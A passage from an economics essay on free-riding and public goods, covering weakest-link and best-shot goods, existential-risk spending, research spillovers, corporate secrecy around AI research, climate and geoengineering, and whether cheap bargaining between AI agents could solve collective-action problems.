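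Status is the exception with the most direct experimental evidence. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, put students in groups of five and gave each of them 60 tokens a round for ten rounds. A token they kept earned them one cent, and a token they contributed earned half a cent for everyone in the group. Each student therefore earned most by contributing nothing, but the group earned most if everyone contributed everything. The average contributions were:

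- 44% of tokens when students saw only their earnings.
- 23% when they also saw how their earnings ranked in the group.
- 13% when Andreoni paid them by rank, from 95 cents a round for first place down to 65 cents for last.

About two-thirds of the drop came from showing students their rank without tying any money to it. Andreoni suggests that the rankings may have distracted students from helping one another, but they may also have helped confused students see that free-riding paid more. He takes the remaining 13% as a measure of confusion, since almost nobody would have reason to come last on purpose.

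Free-riding was the most profitable choice in all three versions, so the experiment mainly shows that competition suppresses generosity. It doesn't test large owners who would otherwise contribute out of self-interest. An owner who wants to give out of kindness might still be wise to stop their AI from telling them where they rank.

Competition can also stop punishment from sustaining contributions. Paál and Bereczkei (2015), in *Punishment as a Means of Competition*, ran a strongly competitive public goods game in which 80 people could punish one another. Contributions still fell steadily. The amount people contributed had no significant effect on how much they were punished, because players mostly used punishment to improve their own rank.

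Other kinds of competition can increase contributions. In *Rank-Order Competition in the Voluntary Provision of Impure Public Goods*, Angelovski, Neugebauer and Servátka gave the highest contributors a larger share of the good itself, and the median contribution was everything a player had. This works only if people can be given unequal access to the good. The sponsors of a research programme could perhaps see its results early, but the sponsors of an asteroid deflection can't be given a larger share of the protection.

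The threat of losing private wealth can also encourage owners to contribute. In the "tug-of-war" model used in *Competition over Personal Resources Favors Contribution to Shared Resources in Human Groups* (2013), players who fight for a larger fraction of a resource reduce the total, and such fights can make contributing to a shared resource more attractive. One likely reason is that rivals can take an owner's private wealth but not its access to something everyone shares.

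Competition between groups has a similar effect. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* (Puurtinen and Mappes, 2008) found that such competition raised cooperation within each group, along with anger and guilt over free-riding. Rival alliances of owners might therefore pay generously for goods that only their own members enjoy, such as a shared army. A global public good also benefits the rival alliance, so an alliance that pays for one by itself loses share, as A did.

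## Existential security, research, knowledge and climate compared

In most of the examples so far, contributions add up, so a thousand payments of 20 buy a thousand interceptors. Many public goods work differently. A sea wall protects an island only as well as the wall's lowest stretch does, while only one laboratory has to find a vaccine. This difference greatly affects how much free-riding to expect.

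### Sum, weakest link and best shot

A public good's aggregation technology is the rule that determines how much of the good separate contributions produce. Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) compares three such rules. Under the sum rule, the supply is the total of everyone's contributions. Under the weakest-link rule, it equals the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest.

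Suppose A and B each decide whether to pay 6, and the complete good is worth 10 to each of them. With a sum good, each payment supplies half. With a weakest-link good, there is nothing unless both pay. With a best-shot good, one payment supplies everything and a second is wasted. A's gain comes first in each cell:

| | Sum | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
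| Only A pays | −1, 5 | −6, 0 | 4, 10 |
| Neither pays | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The sum column is the free-riding problem from the earlier examples, in which neither owner pays.

With a weakest-link good, nobody can free-ride. If B pays, A gets 4 by paying and nothing by holding back. But if A expects B to hold back, A should hold back too, so both paying and neither paying are equilibria. The owners need to trust each other to pay, but once they do, neither has a reason to cheat.

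With a best-shot good, A wants to pay if B won't and to hold back if B will. One owner paying is an equilibrium and is efficient, but each would prefer that the other paid. If they can't communicate and both choose at random, in equilibrium each pays with a probability of 40%, so there is a 36% chance that neither does. With a thousand owners, the chance that nobody pays is about 60%, because each owner is less likely to pay when more others could.

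Hirshleifer concluded that underprovision is considerably milder under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and worse under the best-shot rule. He thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theory with players who chose one after the other, and the results strongly supported it.

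Weakest-link goods get harder to supply as groups grow, though. In the example, an owner should pay only if it is at least 60% sure that everyone else will. If each of 999 other owners pays with a probability of 99.9%, the chance that they all do is only 37%. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil found the same problem in the laboratory in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Most pairs who played together repeatedly reached the best outcome, but in groups of 14 to 16 the smallest contribution fell to the lowest possible level within a few rounds. AI that could show owners whether the others had paid would help a lot, since each owner wants to pay if all the others do.

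Most real goods fall somewhere between the three rules. In slides for a United Nations meeting, the economist Todd Sandler (2023) also listed threshold goods, which need a minimum total contribution, and "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods. With a weaker-link good, the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) finds that suitable institutions can increase cooperation on both weaker-link and better-shot goods. Buchholz and Sandler's survey *Global Public Goods* (2021) lists four properties that affect how well the world supplies a good: its aggregation technology, non-rivalry, non-excludability and how far its benefits spread.

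The economist Scott Barrett applied the three rules to global problems in *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, an essay written for *Resources* just after the December 2007 Bali climate conference. His examples were asteroid defence for best shot, smallpox eradication for weakest link and climate change for sum. He considered climate change the hardest and was confident that someone would deal with an asteroid.

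That seems to conflict with Hirshleifer's finding that best-shot goods do worst, but the stakes explain most of the difference. In a large group of owners who can't communicate, the chance that nobody pays is roughly the cost divided by the benefit to one owner. In the game, the cost was 6 and the benefit was 10, so the chance was about 60%. If the cost stayed the same and the benefit to each owner were 1,000, it would be about 0.6%.

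### Existential security

Existential security means a low risk of catastrophes, such as extinction, that would destroy humanity's long-term potential. It consists of several goods with different aggregation technologies.

The asteroid fund was a sum good because each payment bought one more interceptor. A real deflection might need only one successful mission, and Barrett argues that a single country would have good reason to pay for it alone. NASA's DART mission provides some evidence for this. In 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos and shortened the asteroid's orbit by about half an hour. The United States paid nearly all of the roughly $325 million cost, although the whole world benefits.

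Engineered pandemics are a weaker-link problem. Suppose a thousand laboratories work with dangerous pathogens. Each year, 999 of them each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a pandemic, and one careless laboratory has a one-in-a-hundred chance, so the total risk is about 1.1%. Halving the risk at all 999 careful laboratories would lower the total to 1.05%, while halving it at the careless one would lower the total to 0.6%.

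So a careful owner may do best to spend money on making another owner more careful. In the weakest-link game, if B can afford only 3, A can pay the other 3 and still come out 1 ahead. Smallpox eradication was similar. Barrett notes that nearly all the deaths were in poor countries, but rich countries also gained because they could stop using a costly and dangerous vaccine. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977. Barrett thought eradication would probably have failed if the world had tried it in 2007, because Somalia no longer had a working government.

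Payments don't help if the owner who is the weakest link wants a catastrophe. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to kill large numbers of people with biological agents, but a lack of technology and expertise held it back. AI could supply some of that expertise even if every AI were perfectly aligned with its owner, because one of the owners might be a group like Aum Shinrikyo.

#### Future generations can't pay

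The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that existential security is a global public good whose benefits go largely to future generations. This makes the shortfall worse than for an ordinary global good. A country deciding how much to spend on it ignores the benefits to foreigners, and even a world government that cared only about living people would ignore the benefits to everyone born later. If a hundred generations of the same size could follow this one, people alive today would be only about 1% of the potential beneficiaries.

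People who don't exist yet can't offer to pay, sign a contract or vote. Governments can pass some of the cost on to them by borrowing, but someone alive now still has to decide that the project is worth it.

#### What self-interest would already pay for

Living people may have so much at stake in a catastrophe that their own interests justify far more spending on prevention than there is now. Shulman and Thornley argue this in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the cost-benefit methods that the US government applies to road safety and pollution.

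They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: existential risks of 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply at least a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion people or more, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The average American would therefore have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

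Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures against all three risks, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens and research on AI safety. They expect the measures to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The value to the United States works out as follows:

1. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
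2. For 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the measures would be worth $517 billion to them alone. These assumptions are all conservative. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, and with the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

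The argument's weak point is its estimate of how much the measures would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it mainly by saying that the required reduction is small, since the measures need to prevent a catastrophe in only one of every thousand worlds like ours. Their case for pandemic spending is stronger. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so reducing the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. They expect their pandemic measures to cost less than that and achieve more.

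If this is right, most of the current shortfall in the United States comes from voters and politicians neglecting their own interests rather than from free-riding on other countries, because the country would gain even if it paid for everything itself. An aligned AI could help, since it would presumably tell a self-interested government that it was turning down a project worth several times its cost.

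But this spending is worthwhile only for a very large owner. A country with the same incomes and a tenth of the population would gain about $65 billion, so it wouldn't spend $400 billion. Even the United States would spend too little. Shulman and Thornley imagine a further $1 trillion programme that cuts the risk by another 0.1 percentage points. On their conservative figures, the United States shouldn't fund it alone, but a coalition should. If people in other countries valued their lives at even a tenth of the American figure, the programme would be worth about $2.4 trillion to the world.

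Some goods also do little for anyone alive today, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilization after a collapse. Shulman and Thornley call these pure longtermist goods and say governments should fund them to the extent that living people are willing to pay. Bostrom's problem is most serious for goods like these. For vaccines and pathogen monitoring, Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that gave overwhelming weight to future generations.

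### Basic research

Research is partly a best-shot good, because once someone has proved a theorem, a second proof adds little. It is also partly a sum good, since many small results build on one another.

Economists have tried to measure how much of the benefit of research goes to whoever pays for it. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, used data on American firms from 1981 to 2001. They used each firm's patents to identify other firms doing similar research, and its sales to identify its competitors. This let them separate how much a firm's research helps firms that use similar technology from how much business it takes from rivals. They estimated a return of about 55% to society and 21% to the firm. A later study by Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, with data up to 2015, estimated that the social return was about four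 times the private one.

Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimated the return on research for the whole economy instead. The United States spends about 2.7% of its income on research each year, and income per person grows by about 1.8%. If research causes all of that growth, a year's research permanently raises income by 1.8%. At a discount rate of 5%, this is worth 0.018/0.05, or 36% of a year's income, which is 13 times what the research cost. The true return is lower because other investments also contribute to growth and research takes years to pay off, but Jones and Summers still found it hard to get the estimate below 4 times the cost.

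In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus compared productivity growth between 1948 and 2001 with the extra profits that firms made from it. He estimated that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total gains from innovation, and most of the rest went to consumers. This share is much lower than the comparison of 21% with 55% would suggest, probably in part because the firm-level study mostly counts gains to other firms and misses much of what customers gain.

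These figures are for research in general, much of it commercial. The share captured is probably even smaller for basic research, which often yields no product to sell.

#### Patents, prizes and secrecy

Innovators capture some of the value they create only because they can partly exclude others. A patent usually gives an inventor the sole right to an invention for 20 years from filing. This makes the invention something like a club good, with the usual drawback that the owner turns away people whose use would cost nothing. Patents don't cover theorems or laws of nature, so they do little for the most basic research.

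A prize rewards the researcher and leaves everyone free to use the result. In 1714 the British government offered up to £20,000 for a practical way to find a ship's longitude at sea. But someone has to fund the prize, and everyone who wants the discovery would rather someone else paid.

Firms can keep knowledge secret without legal protection, but the secrecy may not last long. Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) and found that rivals usually had detailed information about a new product or process within about a year. Very capable AI could shorten that time by working out how a rival's product was made. It could also lengthen it, because a firm that uses AI to do its research has fewer employees who can leave for a competitor.

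#### Larger populations and longer lives

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib are more optimistic about research in the far future. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), which defends markets and democratic government as the best way to manage that future, they point out that discoveries are non-rival, so the cost per person falls as the population rises. A discovery that costs 1 million comes to 1,000 each for a thousand people and 1 each for a million people.

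This makes research more worthwhile for the group, but it doesn't give any one person a better reason to pay. If the discovery is worth 10 to each of a million people, they would gain 10 million in total, but each would still be better off leaving the others to pay. Goldstein and Salib accept that some research will still need subsidies, patents or prizes. If they are right, those policies would cost each taxpayer less, which could make them easier to agree on.

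They also argue that people or AIs who live for thousands of years will have more reason to invest in research, since they will be around to enjoy the growth it brings. How much more depends on the interest rate. Suppose a discovery adds 1 a year to an owner's income. At an interest rate of 2%, the discovery is worth about 27 to an owner with forty years left and 50 to one who lives forever. Living forever less than doubles the incentive, because income in the distant future is worth little today.

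Research that permanently speeds up growth gives a larger effect. If it raises annual growth from 2% to 2.1% and the discount rate is 5%, an owner with forty years left gains about 0.4 of its current annual income, while an immortal owner gains about 1.15, or about three times as much. But with a thousand equal owners, each ignores 99.9% of the benefit, so tripling an owner's incentive still leaves it far below the total benefit. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that selfish long-lived agents would, all else equal, rather invest in private goods.

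Long lives might do more for existential security. Bostrom's difficulty was that the people who would benefit most can't pay for it because they haven't been born. If today's owners expect to live for millennia, many of the people who would benefit most are already alive and have money.

### Shared knowledge

Once knowledge exists, sharing it costs almost nothing. An owner can underprovide it by keeping it secret, so its supply depends on when owners prefer to publish. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies published some of their knowledge and kept some secret.

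On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a large set of new mathematical results from an internal model (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) counts 722 papers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that they cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems OpenAI gave the model, and that 63% of the 372 are fully solved. Many of the proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Anyone can read and use all of this work for free.

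OpenAI shared much less about how to produce such proofs. According to Leech and colleagues, only ten proofs came with OpenAI's prompts, and only those ten had summaries of the model's attempts. OpenAI had not yet released the model, though it said it was working on a responsible release. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. At that price, OpenAI could cheaply provide proofs as a public good while keeping the model private.

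Anthropic faced a harder choice a month later. It had given the independent evaluator METR access to internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep confidential details from speeding up its rivals.

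A British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the redacted material (White 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White called it "highly commercially sensitive" and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

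Competition for shares can explain the difference. Suppose A and B hold 50 each, and A finds a proof that makes everyone 1% richer. A can publish it and keep half of the total. Now suppose A finds a better way to train AI, which raises its own holdings to 55. If A keeps the method secret, its share is 52.4%. If A publishes it and B's holdings also rise to 55, A's share falls back to 50%, even though A still holds 55.

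The redactions could also benefit everyone. If faster AI development is dangerous, withholding information about how to speed it up contributes to existential security. But a company that wanted to protect its lead would redact much the same things as one that wanted to prevent a race, so outsiders can't easily tell which motive a company has.

Letting METR read the evidence was a partial solution. Rivals didn't get the details, and the public got METR's conclusions and a list of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. But the public has to trust METR's reading of the evidence it couldn't discuss.

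### A stable climate

The climate depends on the sum of everyone's emissions. In his essay, Barrett pointed out that even the United States and China, the two largest emitters, were each responsible for no more than a quarter of the problem. If only a few countries cut their emissions, some polluting industries are likely to move elsewhere, which undoes part of the benefit.

The social cost of carbon is an estimate of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. A global figure counts harm to everyone, and a national figure counts only harm to one country. The gap between the two is what a self-interested country ignores. Here are some estimates:

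| Estimate | Global cost per ton | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Ricke and colleagues (2018) | $417 | $48 |
| US Environmental Protection Agency (2023) | $190 | no comparable central figure |
| Bilal and Känzig (2024) | $1,056 | $211 |

The first estimate, from *Country-level social cost of carbon*, puts the United States' share of the harm at about 12%. India's cost was the highest of any country, at $86 a ton, but that was only about a fifth of the global total. A measure that cuts emissions for $100 a ton would benefit the world if every country adopted it, but neither India nor the United States would gain by adopting it alone. One of a thousand equal owners would gain about 42 cents for each ton cut.

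The first Trump administration counted mainly domestic harm and put the social cost of carbon at roughly $1 to $7 a ton. The Biden administration also counted harm to foreigners. Shulman and Thornley note that including that harm changes important decisions, such as how strictly to regulate power plants and vehicles.

Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig got much higher damage estimates in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* because they studied how economies respond to changes in global temperature. Most earlier work used each country's local temperature, which is less closely tied to extreme weather. They estimate that the United States would gain from many emissions cuts even if no other country joined in. This resembles Shulman and Thornley's argument about catastrophes, although the United States would still ignore about 80% of the harm. The historical record contains few large changes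 in global temperature, so I would treat the exact numbers with caution.

AI could reduce the problem by making clean energy cheaper. Once clean power costs less than coal, owners switch to it for their own benefit, whether or not they care about the climate. But cheap clean power doesn't remove the carbon already in the air, and data centres add to the demand for electricity.

#### When one owner can do too much

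Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space. The most studied method is to spray tiny particles from aircraft into the upper atmosphere. Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years of deployment*, estimated an average cost of about $2.25 billion a year. Dozens of countries and some individuals could afford that.

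At this price, the worry is that one owner will pay for more cooling than the others want, rather than that nobody will pay. Suppose three owners want different amounts of cooling: A wants none, B wants 1 degree and C wants 2 degrees. Any of them can add cooling cheaply, but nobody can remove it. C will add particles until the planet has cooled by 2 degrees, whatever A and B do. If each owner's loss is the square of the difference between the actual cooling and the amount it wanted, A loses 4, B loses 1 and C loses nothing, for a total of 5. With 1 degree of cooling, the total would be 2.

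The economist Martin Weitzman called this the "free-driver" problem in a 2015 paper on how countries might vote on geoengineering. The owner who wants the most cooling sets the temperature for everyone. A and B might be able to warm the planet again, for instance by releasing a powerful greenhouse gas, but then each side would be paying to undo what the other had done.

Small attempts have already happened. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets launched balloons from Mexico carrying sulphur dioxide, without asking the government. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate. In January 2023 Mexico said it would ban such experiments.

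Mistakes in estimating risk make this problem worse. Even if every owner wants the same climate, the one who most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead. Shulman and Thornley describe the same pattern for companies deciding whether to deploy dangerous AI. It also applies to publishing research, since one careless laboratory can publish how to make a pathogen even if a hundred others have kept it secret. Good AI advisers should reduce these mistakes, but they won't help if the owners want different things.

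### The goods side by side

The shortfalls below are rough judgements for a world with many self-interested owners and no binding agreement between them.

| Good | Aggregation technology | Degree of exclusion | Likely shortfall | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid defence | Close to best shot | None | Small if one owner gains enough to pay alone, otherwise possibly total | Cheaper missions, so smaller owners could pay alone |
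| Pandemic prevention | Weaker link | Slight, since owners can shelter themselves | Large where careless owners get no help or pressure | Better detection, but more people able to make pathogens |
| Basic research | Best shot and sum | Partial, through patents and secrecy | Large, with social returns several times private ones | Cheaper discoveries and faster copying |
| Shared knowledge | Best shot | Nearly complete before publication, almost none after | Small for proofs, large for methods that help rivals | More results to share, and more to gain from hiding how to get them |
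| Emissions cuts | Sum | None | Large, since even the United States ignores 80% or more of the harm | Cheaper clean energy, but more demand for electricity |
| Solar geoengineering | Close to best shot, since the owner who wants the most sets the level | None | Probably too much rather than too little | More owners able to act alone, with better forecasts of the results |

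## Whether cheap bargaining between AI agents solves free-riding

The thousand owners in the asteroid example would all gain from a contract that made everyone pay. Economists have argued since 1960 that people will find and sign deals like this if bargaining is cheap enough, and AI agents could make it very cheap.

### The Coase theorem

Suppose A's mine pollutes a river and causes 60 a year in damage to B's farm downstream. A filter would cost 40 a year. If B has a right to clean water, A buys the filter because it is cheaper than compensating B. If A has a right to pollute, B pays A between 40 and 60 a year to install it. The river is clean in both cases, and the right determines who pays.

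The economist Ronald Coase made this argument in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), and George Stigler named it the Coase theorem in a 1966 textbook. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, reports that there are dozens of versions, many of them inconsistent with one another, and that no formal proof has won general acceptance. The version that Medema considers valid makes two claims:

- If agents are rational and transacting costs nothing, they will allocate resources efficiently, whoever held the rights to begin with.
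- They will reach the same efficient allocation whoever held the rights, provided that moving private wealth between them doesn't change which allocation is efficient, and that no agent's wealth limits what it can bid.

Only the claim about efficiency matters for underprovision. The claim about reaching the same allocation fails for owners like Bergstrom's Claude and Dorothy, because the efficient amount of the good depended on which of them held the wealth.

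According to Medema, Coase used costless bargaining as a convenient fiction to criticise other economists, not to prove a theorem, and spent about two-thirds of "The Problem of Social Cost" on a different approach that accounted for the costs of coordination.

*Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives a modern version of the theorem, which requires well-defined and perfectly enforced property rights, complete information among the parties, and costless negotiation. Economists added the information condition after Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that hidden information can make some losses unavoidable.

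### Krier's case for AI bargainers

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier argues that AI could enormously cut the costs of bargaining: finding the people a decision affects, negotiating with them and enforcing the result. In the past these costs were so high that governments imposed general rules instead. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

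In Krier's proposal, each person's AI agent has detailed information about their preferences and can negotiate with millions of other agents. If your child has asthma, your agent can set a higher price for diesel trucks to enter your street. A delivery truck's agent then works out whether to pay you and your neighbours or take another route. Krier thinks a negotiation that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies. Automated escrow accounts would handle most enforcement, with courts as a backstop.

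Agents could also form coalitions almost instantly. If a factory wanted to emit more pollution, the agents of 10,000 residents could jointly name a single price for accepting it. To discourage residents from demanding absurd sums, Krier suggests a bargaining club in which each member privately enters the lowest payment it would accept. Everyone receives the same payment if the deal goes through, so a member who exaggerates risks blocking the deal and can't raise its own payment. Krier expects agents to start with small matters such as the office thermostat and move on to urban planning. He thinks this could eventually lead to "funding national public goods".

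In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues agree that AI agents will make it cheaper to search, communicate, write and enforce contracts, and verify identities. But they also expect new problems, such as congestion and prices that are hard to understand. A commenter on Krier's essay gave the example of hiring, where AI lets people send large numbers of customised applications, which makes it harder for employers to tell who really wants the job.

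A bigger difficulty is that most of Krier's examples involve someone with a right to refuse. Suppose the factory's pollution costs each of the 10,000 residents 10, and a filter would cost 20,000. If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory buys the filter, because otherwise it would have to pay them 100,000 in compensation. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents have to raise the 20,000 themselves, and each would rather leave that to the others. The thousand owners are in the same position with an asteroid, since there is nobody they can claim compensation from.

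Krier also acknowledges that bargaining would not work with a terrorist who wants to release a pathogen, and that the agents could do little to stop one. He says that if a new technology let one person threaten civilisation, nobody could put a price on that risk, and the state would have to forbid the activity. He considers this the state's first job, along with enforcing the contracts that agents make.

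This removes some parts of existential security from the bargaining, but not all. Vaccines, pathogen monitoring and asteroid defence have ordinary costs, and owners can say what they would pay for them. Cheap bargaining should be most likely to solve free-riding for goods like these.

### Deciding whether to bargain at all

Dixit and Olson (2000), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that earlier writers missed part of what "voluntary" means, which is that each party first decides alone whether to take part in the bargaining. Those who take part may bargain perfectly, but everyone else enjoys the public good for free.

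Suppose ten owners could build a project that costs 10 and is worth 3 to each of them. The owners who join split the cost equally, and they build it only if their total benefit exceeds the cost. Three joiners would get 9 in benefits for a cost of 10, so at least four must join.

| Number who join | Each joiner gains | Each outsider gains |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 |
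| 9 | 1.89 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | no outsiders |

All ten joining is not an equilibrium, because an owner who leaves gains 3 instead of 2. Exactly four joining is an equilibrium. If one of the four leaves, the project collapses and the leaver loses 0.5. A fifth owner who joins pays 2 for a benefit they would get anyway.

The outcome with four joiners is efficient, since the owners build the project. But the four joiners gain only 0.5 each while the other six gain 3, so every owner would rather be one of the six. Ten owners can form 210 different groups of four, and the rules of the game don't favour any of these groups.

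If the owners can't settle who joins, they might all choose at random. In equilibrium each joins with a probability of about 12.8%, which makes joining and staying out equally attractive:

- There is a 7.8% chance that exactly three of the others join. Joining then makes the project happen and gains 0.5, which is worth 0.039 on average.
- There is a 2.0% chance that four or more of the others join. Joining then wastes about 1.95, which costs 0.039 on average.

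With these odds, the chance that at least four owners join is 3.0%, so the owners almost never build the project, even though it is worth 30 and costs 10. Each owner's expected gain is about 0.06, compared with an average of 2 if they always built it.

Hong and Karp (2012), in *International Environmental Agreements with Mixed Strategies and Investment*, defend the assumption that parties choose at random whether to join a treaty. They argue that identical countries have no obvious way to decide which of them should join, and that real negotiations are unpredictable.

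AI agents could deal with this problem fairly easily by choosing four owners in a public lottery. A chosen owner who expects the other three to join will also join, because joining gains 0.5 and refusing gains nothing. Before the draw, each owner expects to gain 2. Krier describes something similar when he says that agents could condition their actions on shared signals.

However, the lottery works only if the owners won't draw again when the chosen owner refuses. If they would, the chosen owner does better to refuse and wait for someone else to pay. Fast bargaining makes this worse, because agents that can hold a lottery in a second can easily hold another.

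#### Larger groups and goods of any size

Random participation works even less well in large groups. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) studies a related game in which contributors lose their money if too few others contribute. It proves that even in the best symmetric equilibrium, the chance of providing the good falls as the group grows. If the good requires six contributors and contributing costs a fifth of the benefit, no symmetric equilibrium provides it at all once the group has more than 22 members.

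When a good can be provided in any amount, the outcome can be inefficient even if owners know exactly who will join. In the treaty model that Hong and Karp start from, each country can cut emissions by one unit. Suppose a one-unit cut costs the country that makes it 3.2 and is worth 1 to every country. Three members wouldn't gain from cutting together, but four would, so four countries join and the rest free-ride. With a hundred countries, the treaty would achieve 4% of the possible gain.

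Cheaper technology can even make this outcome worse. If AI lowered the cost of a unit from 3.2 to 2.8, three countries would be enough to make the treaty worthwhile, so membership would shrink to three. Hong and Karp find that when countries join at random and cuts become very cheap, participation rises and nearly solves the problem. But this happens only when a unit costs a country barely more than its own benefit, so each country is already almost willing to make the cuts alone.

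### Why small bargaining costs matter

Dixit and Olson find outcomes that range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, depending on the details. They also find that even very small transaction costs eliminate the fully efficient outcome.

An extension of the example shows how this can happen. Suppose the ten owners can meet as often as they like, and those who attend refuse to build unless all ten are there. If meetings are free, this threat is believable, because nine owners would gain 1.89 each by building at once but 2 each by waiting for the tenth. An owner who stays away only delays the project, so no owner has a reason to stay away.

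If each extra meeting costs an owner more than 0.11, the nine do better by building without the tenth, who gains 3 and pays nothing. Every owner can work this out in advance, so each has a reason to stay away.

In a large group, it takes a much smaller cost of delay to make owners go ahead without a holdout. The asteroid defence system is worth 100 to each of the thousand owners. If 999 of them turn up to fund it, each pays 20.02 instead of 20, so they will wait for the last owner only if waiting costs each of them less than about 0.02.

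Small costs also matter if owners join at random. In the ten-owner example, a joining fee of just 0.007 would leave nobody willing to join in the symmetric equilibrium, although the project is worth 3 to each owner. The equilibrium with four known joiners holds at any fee below 0.5. AI could therefore help a lot by settling who joins, even if it can't eliminate bargaining costs.

### How people behave in the laboratory

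In *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, Hong and Lim (2016) tested Dixit and Olson's game with people. Participants first decided individually whether to join, and those who joined then bargained over the public good. As the theory predicts, the groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than predicted, especially in larger groups. One reason may be that the theory predicts so little provision in large groups that people can hardly do worse.

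Hong and Lim also let participants talk before they decided, and found little evidence that this helped them reach the efficient outcome. This suggests that better communication alone would not be enough. But nothing the participants said was binding, whereas Krier's agents could sign enforceable contracts.

Another laboratory test was less encouraging. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010) found that only a few players joined a coalition when the rules required it to take full account of its members' benefits.

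### When a group can exclude outsiders

Ellingsen and Paltseva show that exclusion may not solve the participation problem. Their example is an island with two families and no electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family. A cheaper one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. The good cable is efficient because its total gain is 16, compared with 15 for the cheaper one.

If both families negotiate, they buy the good cable and gain 8 each. But suppose A refuses to negotiate until B has bought a cable. B could then cut A off, but it earns more by selling A access. If they split the value of that access equally, B gains 5 from buying the cheaper cable and 4 from buying the good one. B therefore buys the cheaper cable, and A gains 10 instead of 8 by refusing.

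The loss is only 1 if one family negotiates. But each wants the other to do it, and if both refuse there is no cable. In the equilibrium where they choose at random, each negotiates with probability five-sevenths, and both refuse about 8% of the time.

Exclusion still helps a lot in larger groups. In one version of Ellingsen and Paltseva's model, a founder signs up members one at a time, and the club later sells access to outsiders for half of what it is worth to them. In a group of a thousand, the club has only two members but supplies about half the efficient quality, compared with 0.1% for an owner who couldn't charge anyone. Clubs that can charge outsiders a larger share of that value get closer to the efficient quality.

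The result for two families also depends on what A can do before it walks away. If A first makes a binding promise to pay 1.5 towards the good cable, B gains 5.5 by buying it, A gains 10.5, and the outcome is efficient. An AI agent could easily leave standing offers like this.

That approach is less reliable with more than two parties. Paltseva and Ellingsen conclude in their later paper, *Confining the Coase Theorem*, that two parties who are free to contract reach an efficient outcome even if participation is voluntary. With three or more, in some situations every equilibrium they consider is inefficient because some parties stay out to free-ride. They suggest that collective ownership of assets could help. If owners held their rockets jointly, for instance, no single owner could abstain when the group decided to use them. But the owners would first have to agree to pool the rockets, and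 some might prefer to stay out of that agreement too.

### Agreements among firms that automate

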